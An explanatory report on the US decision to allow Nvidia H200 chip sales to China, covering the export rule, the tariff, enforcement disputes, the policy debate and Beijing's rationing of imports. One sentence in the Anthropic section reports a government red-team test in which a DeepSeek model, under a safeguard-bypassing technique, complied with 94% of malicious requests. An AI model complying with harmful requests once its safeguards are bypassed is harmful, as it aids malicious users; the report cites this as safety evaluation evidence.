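# The December 2025 decision to allow Nvidia H200 sales to China

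## What did the United States decide, and on what conditions?

On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. A Commerce Department rule and an import tariff put the decision into force in January 2026. Nvidia shipped some of the chips under licence but had stopped by 17 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

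### The controls before December 2025

The H200 is a graphics processing unit, a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres for training (building an AI model from data) and inference (running the finished model to answer requests). Nvidia released the H200 in 2024 as the best data-centre chip of its Hopper generation. By the time of Trump's announcement, Nvidia was selling a newer generation, Blackwell, and preparing the next, Rubin.

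The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses controlled exports, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the aims were to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's progress, including in defence and intelligence. The restrictions responded to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the state puts commercial technology to military use. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that fell just under the limits. BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover those chips, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new limits.

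In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence even for the H20, which in effect banned it until August, when BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on terms that gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Trump said at a news conference that month that he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20% and settled for 15%, according to the Tax Policy Center. But in autumn 2025 the administration refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip. The H200 fell between those two chips, far stronger than the H20 but a generation behind Blackwell.

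### The announcement of 8 December

Trump announced the decision on his social network, Truth Social. He wrote that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries, under conditions that allowed for "continued strong National Security". DW quotes him as writing that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", but he did not specify what the 25% was a percentage of. He had already informed China's leader, Xi Jinping, who he said "responded positively!"

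The decision excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips, Boak (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump says he'll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to 'approved customers'*. Trump said "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers, and the Commerce Department was working out the details. Nvidia welcomed the decision and said that having the department vet commercial customers would "strike a thoughtful balance".

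### The rule of January 2026

Export law changed only when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026, not with the post on social media. Until then, BIS had handled applications to sell the H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refused them unless there was an exceptional reason to approve them. It now reviews them case by case, provided that the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip that does not meet both conditions stays under the presumption of denial.

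Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of speed in US export rules: operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the sum is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The H200 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same because speed is multiplied by bit length. This puts calculations of different precision on one scale. The chip's memory bandwidth is about 4,800 gigabytes per second. Both its TPP and its bandwidth are well under the limits. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, is only just under the TPP limit. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 exceeds both limits.

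Passing the two tests earns nothing by itself. The exporter must also certify, with supporting data, that:

- total exports of the product to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there;
- the sales will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer, allowing for normal lead times;
- making the chips for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for US users;
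- an independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment before export;
- the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and no barred organisation will have remote access to them;
- the Chinese recipient has know-your-customer (KYC) checks, by which it establishes who is using the chips, and physical security at the site.

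The 50% cap is based on the product's total US shipments, from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application. H200s that American companies bought in 2024 therefore raise the number that can be exported to China in 2026, even though most of those companies have since switched to Blackwell chips. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that the cap would allow exports of about 850,000 H200s. A chip that Nvidia designed for China alone would have a cap of zero, because it would have no US shipments.

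The White House called the laboratory test a "security review", but the rule only has the laboratory confirm that the chip's speed, memory and connections are no better than the exporter stated. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, and it may test a sample from each batch. The test would detect a shipment of chips more powerful than the H200, but it does not cover who uses the chips afterwards.

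The know-your-customer (KYC) conditions are mostly about cloud computing, since a Chinese cloud company can rent out an H200 to anyone with an internet connection. The exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other places. A cloud provider must not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give the military remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

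Chinese-owned data centres outside China do not benefit from these changes, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, wherever they want to put the chips. In November 2026 it also restricted exports of chips that Chinese companies would rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments.

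An exporter that meets every condition qualifies for a review, but BIS can still refuse the licence. CNAS points out that the administration can also rewrite the rule at any time or approve exports above the cap, and therefore treats the rule more as a statement of current policy than as a hard limit.

### How the government collects its 25%

TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the H200 in Taiwan. Under the January rule, only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, so shipments straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. The chips must enter the United States for testing before going to China, and the importer pays a tariff of 25% of their value on entry.

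Trump set the tariff by a proclamation of 14 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust imports that threaten national security. The tariff covers very few products. According to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), one band covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls in this band, and the MI325X falls in a second.

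Trump then exempted chips for US data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector, so the tariff applies to little except chips that will be re-exported. He also ruled out drawback, the refund that US customs law ordinarily allows on imported goods that are later exported. Otherwise Nvidia could have reclaimed most of the tariff once the chips left for China.

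A charge on the export itself would have been simpler, but it would face two legal obstacles. The Export Clause of the Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids any fee in connection with an application for an export licence. The lawyer Vivian Dong (2026) argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the import tariff is an attempt to get round both. In her view, collecting the money at customs instead of during licensing still makes the charge an illegal fee and probably an unconstitutional export tax. In the proclamation, Trump cites American dependence on foreign chips as the reason for the tariff.

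The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (March 2026) leaves open whether the tariff is lawful. Defenders of the tariff can say that it might also apply to some chips for domestic use, that a chip made in America and sold to China would escape it, and that courts have usually deferred to presidents on Section 232. The Supreme Court also remarked in February 2026 that Section 232 authorises duties, unlike the emergency law behind some of Trump's other tariffs. But the exemptions are so broad that the tariff may apply only to exports, and the chips would probably not enter the United States at all if BIS did not require them to be tested there. That last point looks like the hardest for the government to answer, because the government is requiring the same imports that the tariff is supposed to reduce.

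A court may never rule on the arrangement. Nvidia has little reason to sue, because it could lose the licences if it won. Dong thinks that rival chipmakers, cloud providers and American customers facing delays would all have standing. The Congressional Research Service mentions only one suit, in which two Nvidia shareholders asked a Delaware court for access to company records. They did not ask the court to undo the arrangement.

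*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that the charge could raise at most $6.75 billion, about 0.13% of federal tax revenue in 2025.

### The dispute over enforcement

Most of the conditions are promises by exporters and their customers, and critics of the rule doubt that these promises can be enforced. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary, Chris McGuire argues that to enforce them, BIS would have to show that a certification was knowingly false, which he calls "difficult, if not impossible".

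The promise that sales to China will not delay American orders seems hard to keep if Chinese orders are large, and even harder to verify. The H200 is made with the same TSMC production process as Blackwell chips and needs the same advanced packaging. Even before the rule, TSMC's chief executive had said that its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, CNAS notes, and SK Hynix, the largest maker of the high-bandwidth memory that both chips need, had sold its entire output through 2026. IAPS observes that an American customer whose order was delayed might complain to BIS, but would have to show that exports were the cause, while the foundries have no incentive to reveal how they divide their capacity.

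An H200 has no "kill switch", so once the chips are in China, BIS's main threat is to refuse the next licence. IAPS considers that a weak threat against a buyer who has already received hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction. Chips can also change hands. CNAS cites the case of Huawei, which is under US sanctions and probably used another Chinese company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. BIS could require technology that reports a chip's location, and Nvidia has reportedly developed some. CNAS calls this a partial remedy, because prohibited users could still use chips in an approved data centre over the cloud.

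The sharpest criticism concerns the buyers, which would run the KYC checks themselves. McGuire expected them to be cloud providers such as Alibaba and Tencent and AI developers such as DeepSeek, all of which, he writes, have documented relationships with China's military and security services. The US Defense Department lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". Chinese law obliges companies to assist the military and the security services, and CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect Alibaba to screen and report customers against the wishes of the Communist Party. The main safeguard against Chinese military use of the H200 therefore depends on companies that could not openly refuse to help the military, though none of this is evidence that the military has used one.

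McGuire concluded that BIS would block most exports if it applied the rule faithfully and protect very little if it applied the rule loosely. AsiaOne reports that the United States later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. On McGuire's reading, those approvals applied the rule loosely.

The administration has defended the policy more than it has answered these objections. BIS did commit in the rule to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications, by any methods it thinks appropriate. Mayer Brown expected the 2026 budget to give BIS at least $10 million to enforce the restrictions on who uses these chips and for what. In BIS's press release accompanying the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said, "Export controls should evolve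 with changes in technology, while protecting national security." He added that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Nvidia had not accepted all the proposed conditions by early February, and the disputed conditions included the know-your-customer (KYC) requirement, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing on 10 February that the licence terms were "very detailed" and that Nvidia "must live with" them. Asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on the chips' use, he deferred to Trump.

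## Who supported the decision, who opposed it, and why?

Trump defended the sales mainly on economic grounds. In his post of 8 December, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, he wrote that the policy would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers". He complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions of dollars on "degraded" chips that nobody wanted. His officials and Nvidia added the strategic argument that the sales would hold back Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's. The opponents included former national security officials, members of both parties in Congress and the AI company Anthropic. Most of them thought the United States was giving away its largest advantage over China in AI.

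### Jobs, revenue and research

The claim about jobs and manufacturing is the weakest part of the case for the decision. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, disputed it the next day at the Council on Foreign Relations press briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* (2025). He said that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan regardless of who buys them, and that Nvidia could have earned the same revenue by selling to American customers.

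The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a better economic argument for selling. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* argues that the sales would take money from Chinese competitors and pay for research into Nvidia's next chips. But Chinese orders bring in little extra money for research as long as Nvidia can sell every chip TSMC makes for it. Mowshowitz notes that Nvidia's shares rose only about 1.3% on the announcement and lost half of that within a day, though investors may just have expected one of the two governments to keep volumes small.

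ITIF thought the administration was wrong to take 25% of the sales revenue, arguing that the fee would leave American chipmakers with less to spend on research while China was putting tens of billions of dollars into its own. ITIF wanted the administration to use its trade talks with China to secure access to the Chinese market instead.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that losing the Chinese market harms the United States as well as his company. Brussels Report quotes him as saying that China will "move on" with or without Nvidia and that Chinese researchers will turn to Huawei. He accepts some security restrictions but opposes an all-or-nothing policy.

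### Would the sales hold back Huawei?

David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wanted to sell China as many chips as possible. If Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Huawei loses revenue and experience with customers that it needs to improve its chips. The Washington Post opinion piece *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports* reports that Sacks and his colleagues hoped to keep Chinese customers "addicted" to American chips. Under Secretary Kessler's remark that the sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem" fits this argument.

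ITIF explains how the addiction might work. Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform and the industry standard. Huawei's chips use a different platform, CANN. Switching between them can cause costly delays, so developers who move to CANN because of export controls may never return to CUDA. ITIF also thinks comparing single chips makes Huawei look less competitive than it is, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 Blackwell chips.

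Whether any of this holds Huawei back depends on how many chips it can make. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published the day before the announcement by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, Chinese demand for AI chips far exceeds what Huawei can produce even at its peak. Huawei can therefore sell everything it makes even if Nvidia is in the market, so an H200 adds to China's supply instead of replacing a Huawei chip. Beijing also guarantees Huawei some customers through procurement rules and restrictions on foreign chips in critical infrastructure. IFP expected Chinese chipmakers to keep expanding in any case, citing a forecast that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, would raise its output for Huawei about 2.75-fold during 2026.

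Both sides cite what happened to the H20. Washington let Nvidia sell it again in August 2025, and in September Beijing barred Chinese companies from buying it. ITIF concludes that the American ban had been doing exactly what China wanted. But the episode also shows that Beijing can protect Huawei's home market by itself, and when it does, American permission to sell does not take that market away. Michael Horowitz, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at the Council's briefing that the same strategy had failed in every other product category for 20 to 30 years. Reports that China would invest another $70 billion in domestic chip production appeared within days of Trump's announcement, according to the New York Times opinion piece *Trump Is Helping China Realize Its Dream of A.I. Dominance*.

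IFP's argument is stronger than Sacks's as long as Huawei sells every chip it can make. Sacks's case would improve if Huawei's output caught up with demand, because Nvidia and Huawei would then be competing for the same orders. Chris McGuire, who wants the United States to sell China no AI chips, did not expect Huawei's output to catch up soon. He pointed out at the briefing that, according to Huawei's own published plans, its 2026 chip would be worse than its 2025 chip.

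The software argument is stronger. The New York Times piece says DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly tried and failed to train a new system on Chinese chips in the summer of 2025. That suggests leaving Nvidia is as hard as ITIF says, but also that Chinese developers badly need Nvidia's chips. Mowshowitz doubts the dependence would last. He writes that developers can move most models between chips with a modest loss of efficiency, and that Anthropic runs its own models on chips from three suppliers.

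McGuire shared the goal of making American technology dominant worldwide, but to him that meant American chips in American data centres running American models. He thought Nvidia chips in an Alibaba data centre running DeepSeek's models would help Chinese companies compete in both the data-centre and model businesses.

The sales might even help Huawei directly. Mowshowitz quotes Samuel Hammond, an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, who predicted that Chinese chipmakers would strip H200s for their high-bandwidth memory and put it into Huawei chips, but gave no evidence that anyone had done so. The United States bans exports of that type of memory when it is sold separately, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

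### The lead in computing power

McGuire argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that the United States would have no means of slowing Chinese AI without export controls on chips. He says China matches or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and is behind only in compute, the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. He cites Premier Li Qiang and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who have both named the controls as China's biggest constraint in AI.

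McGuire was worried even though the H200 is a generation old, because a company can link large numbers of older chips into a data centre that can train the most advanced models. With more chips at home, Chinese cloud companies could also build data centres abroad and undercut their American competitors on price. He also worried about a reported plan to allow sales of each Nvidia chip to China 18 months after its launch, which would have made Blackwell chips eligible during 2026.

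Doshi thought the decision would affect much more than chatbots. China already has more engineers and electricity than the United States, and it makes most of the devices AI will run on. If it also had the compute, he argued, it could overtake the United States in robotics and manufacturing and win what Chinese leaders regard as the fourth industrial revolution. He also objected that Trump, who had settled a trade truce with Xi weeks earlier, got nothing in return. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, added that Beijing had learned that Washington backs down under pressure, which weakens any future controls.

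ITIF replies that China does not need the H200 to compete. It puts China's share of the world's data-centre computing power at about a quarter, against 44% for the United States, and says China has a surplus. It considers electricity the scarcer resource and says China has plenty. But the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* puts the mid-2025 shares of AI computing at 74% for the United States and 14% for China. ITIF's figures appear to cover data centres more broadly. Its claim of a surplus is hard to reconcile with its statement that Chinese companies have "strong demand" for the H200. If China has spare electricity but not enough good chips, selling it chips removes the tighter limit on its computing power.

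The opponents conceded some points. McGuire said that a single H200 does not matter and that modest numbers would do much less harm than very large ones. He also thought the sales would make sense if AI turned out to be overvalued, but that premise would contradict the rest of the administration's AI policy. Horowitz said the best defence he could muster was that the export of any one chip is not critical if the competition lasts a generation.

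### Military use

Horowitz opposed the sales anyway, because a military confrontation could come much sooner. He writes that many American commanders believe Xi wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, and that research shows the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia chips.

Members of both parties in Congress share the objection. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that the sales risked "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance". Republicans including John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, have also pressed for limits. The Atlantic Council doubts that selling only to approved companies would keep the chips from military use, given China's policy of military-civil fusion.

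H200s can help the Chinese military even if they stay in commercial data centres. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A better commercial model trained on H200s could serve the same purpose. Doshi nevertheless thought that Washington paid too much attention to the military question. He cared more about who leads the next round of technology than about another American chip in a Chinese missile "that's already quite good".

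### Anthropic and writers on AI risk

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had called for tighter chip controls well before the decision. Six days before Trump announced it, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI.

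Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of the decision, "I think this is crazy", and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published that month, he extended the comparison to Sacks's argument about spreading American technology, which he likened to selling North Korea the weapons and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

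In the essay, Amodei says the stakes are so high because he expects AI systems that amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly within a few years. He argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, but AI that could run surveillance, propaganda and weapons without them would remove that limit. Each generation of AI can also help to build the next, so whoever is ahead during the critical period might become impossible to catch. He thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity and that the critical period will probably fall within those years. On that view, the controls only have to hold until the period has passed.

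Anthropic also values a lead in compute because it believes a close race would harm safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage", it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward. *2028*, a paper the company published in May 2026, argues that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without proper safety testing, and that governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic says that acting now could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give democracies time to set rules and make Beijing more willing to negotiate over safety.

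The paper also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

This argument depends on American companies using a lead over China to be careful, but they also compete with one another, and the lead would not stop that. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks his "aggressively adversarial" framing is unlikely to produce good outcomes.

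Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question. *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that executives at leading American labs expected the H200 sales to bring new competition from companies such as Alibaba. Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, according to The Decoder. Amodei had already rejected that charge in September 2025, saying that chip controls were "not some attempt to manipulate and order the chip market" (*Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI*, Washington Technology, 2025). The company also had something to lose when Amodei criticised Nvidia, one of its backers. Nvidia and Microsoft had said in November 2025 that they planned to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic between them, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026).

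Mowshowitz, who writes mainly about AI and its dangers, opposed the sales for reasons of national security and AI safety. He argued that large sales would damage America's position against China and "our ability to navigate and survive the transition to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought that even people who expect AI to matter less than he does should oppose the sales, because the United States would be arming a competitor for "chump change". He described the decision as unpopular with Congress, policy experts and the public. He could think of only two ways the decision might not be terrible. China might refuse the chips, or the chips might contain a secret remote control, though he had no reason to believe they did.

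### Limits on quantity and quality

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who had advised Biden's commerce secretary, thought the number of chips mattered more than the decision to sell any. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins (2025) argues that a few hundred thousand H200s would help the companies that bought them but leave the American lead largely intact, while several million could upend the competition. He adds that many of the chips in a small sale would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or rented abroad.

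He expected the administration to go slowly, as it had in the Middle East. Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates vast numbers of chips in May 2025, but the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000. The Commerce Department could treat China the same way and hold back each licence until Beijing delivered something, such as rare earth shipments.

He thought even small sales would do harm, because Washington had spent years pressing Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to restrict their own exports to China, and those governments might now ask why they should keep losing business. If they eased their restrictions, that would also hurt Sacks's plan to take Huawei's customers, which works best if Huawei's suppliers cannot buy better chipmaking machines. The most important of those machines come from the Dutch company ASML.

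By April 2026 Phillips-Robins had a more detailed proposal. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, published by the magazine AI Frontiers, accept that the administration will sell chips and ask how it could do so without losing the lead. They recommend two limits:

- **Quality:** the United States would sell only chips that match the best ones China makes in commercial quantities, so that China does not benefit automatically from American progress.
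- **Quantity:** it would cap sales so as to keep total American AI compute at about eight or nine times China's, slightly below their estimate of the current ratio.

The H200 would probably fail the first test, since by their own figures it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C. They also consider the January rule's cap of half of American sales too generous. Moolenaar has proposed a stricter limit that would allow exports only while American compute is at least ten times China's.

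Any such ratio requires an estimate of how much compute China has, and the estimates differ widely. The Trump administration thought that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan admit the problem and suggest choosing a cautious ratio if underestimating China is the greater danger.

Jessica Brandt, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested renting China computing power through American cloud companies instead of selling it chips. The United States could then cut off access at any time, and each renewal would be a chance to negotiate. BIS took the opposite approach in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

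### The bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act would give American customers first refusal on advanced chips that a company wanted to sell to China. Its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill in late 2025. It came "very close to the finish line", McGuire said at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, but Congress left it out. Some members then turned to the SAFE Chips Act, a bill to write the existing controls into law. McGuire suspected they wanted to stop Trump from loosening the controls, and Trump announced the H200 sales soon afterwards.

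The January rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, a requirement McGuire traces to the GAIN AI Act. Because Congress did not make this requirement law, the administration can drop it more easily.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The bill was still pending in June 2026, when Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called it part of "a good first step". It will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

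## How did Beijing and Chinese companies respond, and how many chips arrived?

Chinese technology companies wanted far more H200s than their government would let them import. By early 2026 they had reportedly ordered more than two million. Each chip needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments to enter mainland China. Washington licensed several hundred thousand, and Beijing approved fewer. Nvidia's sales figures suggest that it had delivered roughly 60,000 to 130,000 by late October.

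### Orders and early approvals

The two million figure comes from a company blog, Introl's *The H200 Paradox*. It is more than twice the roughly 850,000 exports CNAS thought the January rule's cap would allow. Buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need, so the figure is better evidence of the companies' eagerness than of how many chips they would have paid for.

Chinese officials at first told companies to buy the H200 only in special circumstances, and David Sacks said that China was rejecting the chip. But early in 2026 Beijing authorised Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to buy a total of 400,000 H200s, according to *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an analysis by Wang and Delach published by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. The companies had not yet placed purchase orders for these chips, which suggests that many of the two million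 chips reportedly ordered were not firm orders either.

Beijing set restrictive terms, and officials were considering requiring companies to buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order. Washington was also slow, with the State Department pressing in early February for tighter conditions and a national security review before customers received licences. Meanwhile, Alibaba went ahead with its own high-end chip, the Zhenwu 810E, for training and inference.

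### The Chinese debate

Wang and Delach read Chinese state media and commentary close to policymakers to study the Chinese debate over the H200. Those who favoured buying said Chinese companies had plenty of ideas and engineers but were short of computing power. With too few good chips, a company trains its models more slowly and can offer them to fewer users. The newspaper Securities Times reported that chips like the H100 and H200 were still better suited to heavy training work.

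Wang and Delach also cite a July 2025 People's Daily interview, according to which the Nvidia chip then available to Chinese buyers was inadequate for training models with trillions of parameters. They call that chip the H200, but it was probably the H20, since Washington still barred the H200. If so, the interview did not assess the H200, though it still shows that China was short of good chips.

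Opponents mainly worried about depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. In April 2025, the Trump administration had halted exports of the H20 after Chinese companies had built systems around it. A December 2025 commentary in Economic Daily argued that a temporary loosening could not restore trust, because companies would still fear interruptions and renewed scrutiny.

Other commentators wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, which needed customers and experience with large deployments. Economic Daily noted that domestic AI chips were already on official procurement lists. The People's Daily interview also warned that Nvidia uses its CUDA software to lock in customers, and called for China to build its own developer tools. Sacks hoped for the same lock-in, so his best argument for selling the chips also gave Beijing a reason to refuse them.

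Some of the distrust was about security. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and state media suggested that foreign chips could be tracked or shut down from abroad. Nvidia denied wrongdoing. Wang and Delach think the suspicion carried over to the H200. American proposals to make exported chips report their location probably added to it.

State media follow official policy, which favours self-reliance, so these sources probably understate how much the companies wanted the chips. Wang and Delach do note that Alibaba and ByteDance hoped to get them.

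### American licences and the first deliveries

By May 2026 Washington had licensed sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The article, citing the Financial Times, says each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips. Ten full allowances would total a million chips, more than CNAS's estimate of the cap, so some companies presumably received smaller allowances. Chris McGuire put the number of licensed but stalled chips at 750,000.

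By then, the main obstacle was that every purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero.

Washington later licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Under Secretary Kessler told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). He was including Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin (2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

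Beijing began to relent that month. The technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could receive permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be fewer than 200,000, half of what Beijing had reportedly approved at the start of the year. It is unclear whether the new approvals replaced the old ones. For inference, officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first.

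This division suits a government that wants both strong AI companies and a strong chip industry. Chinese chips are furthest behind in training, where Nvidia's software also helps most. Inference can give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a large market while they improve. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as the goal.

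The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other companies were expecting similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). That was about a tenth of the largest allowance Washington had granted. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run so many chips.

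### The stockpile in Hong Kong

By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries the Reuters report. One source said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s over the previous few months. Others said small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, but did not say how many.

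Prices on the unofficial market show how scarce the chips were. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. They were asking more than 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington still barred. The H200 figure is an asking price from one source, not a confirmed sale, but a price that high is hard to explain if Chinese companies had lost interest in the chip.

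Chinese companies were also trying to buy weaker Nvidia products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the American export limits. At list price the cards would cost more than $35 billion, or about $12,000 each. The cards may not arrive, because Beijing could block them as it blocked most of the H200s. But the companies would be unlikely to order so many if Chinese chips met their needs.

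Sacks was therefore only partly right that China was rejecting the H200. Chinese companies wanted the chip, but the government rationed it without banning it outright. Beijing let in enough for some companies to train models, but not so many that they could stop buying Chinese chips. This is an inference from officials' actions, because the two Chinese agencies that Reuters approached did not comment.

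### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October, but was "no longer shipping" them there. AsiaOne reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Kress, also the chief financial officer, had taken over the week before, when Huang resigned.

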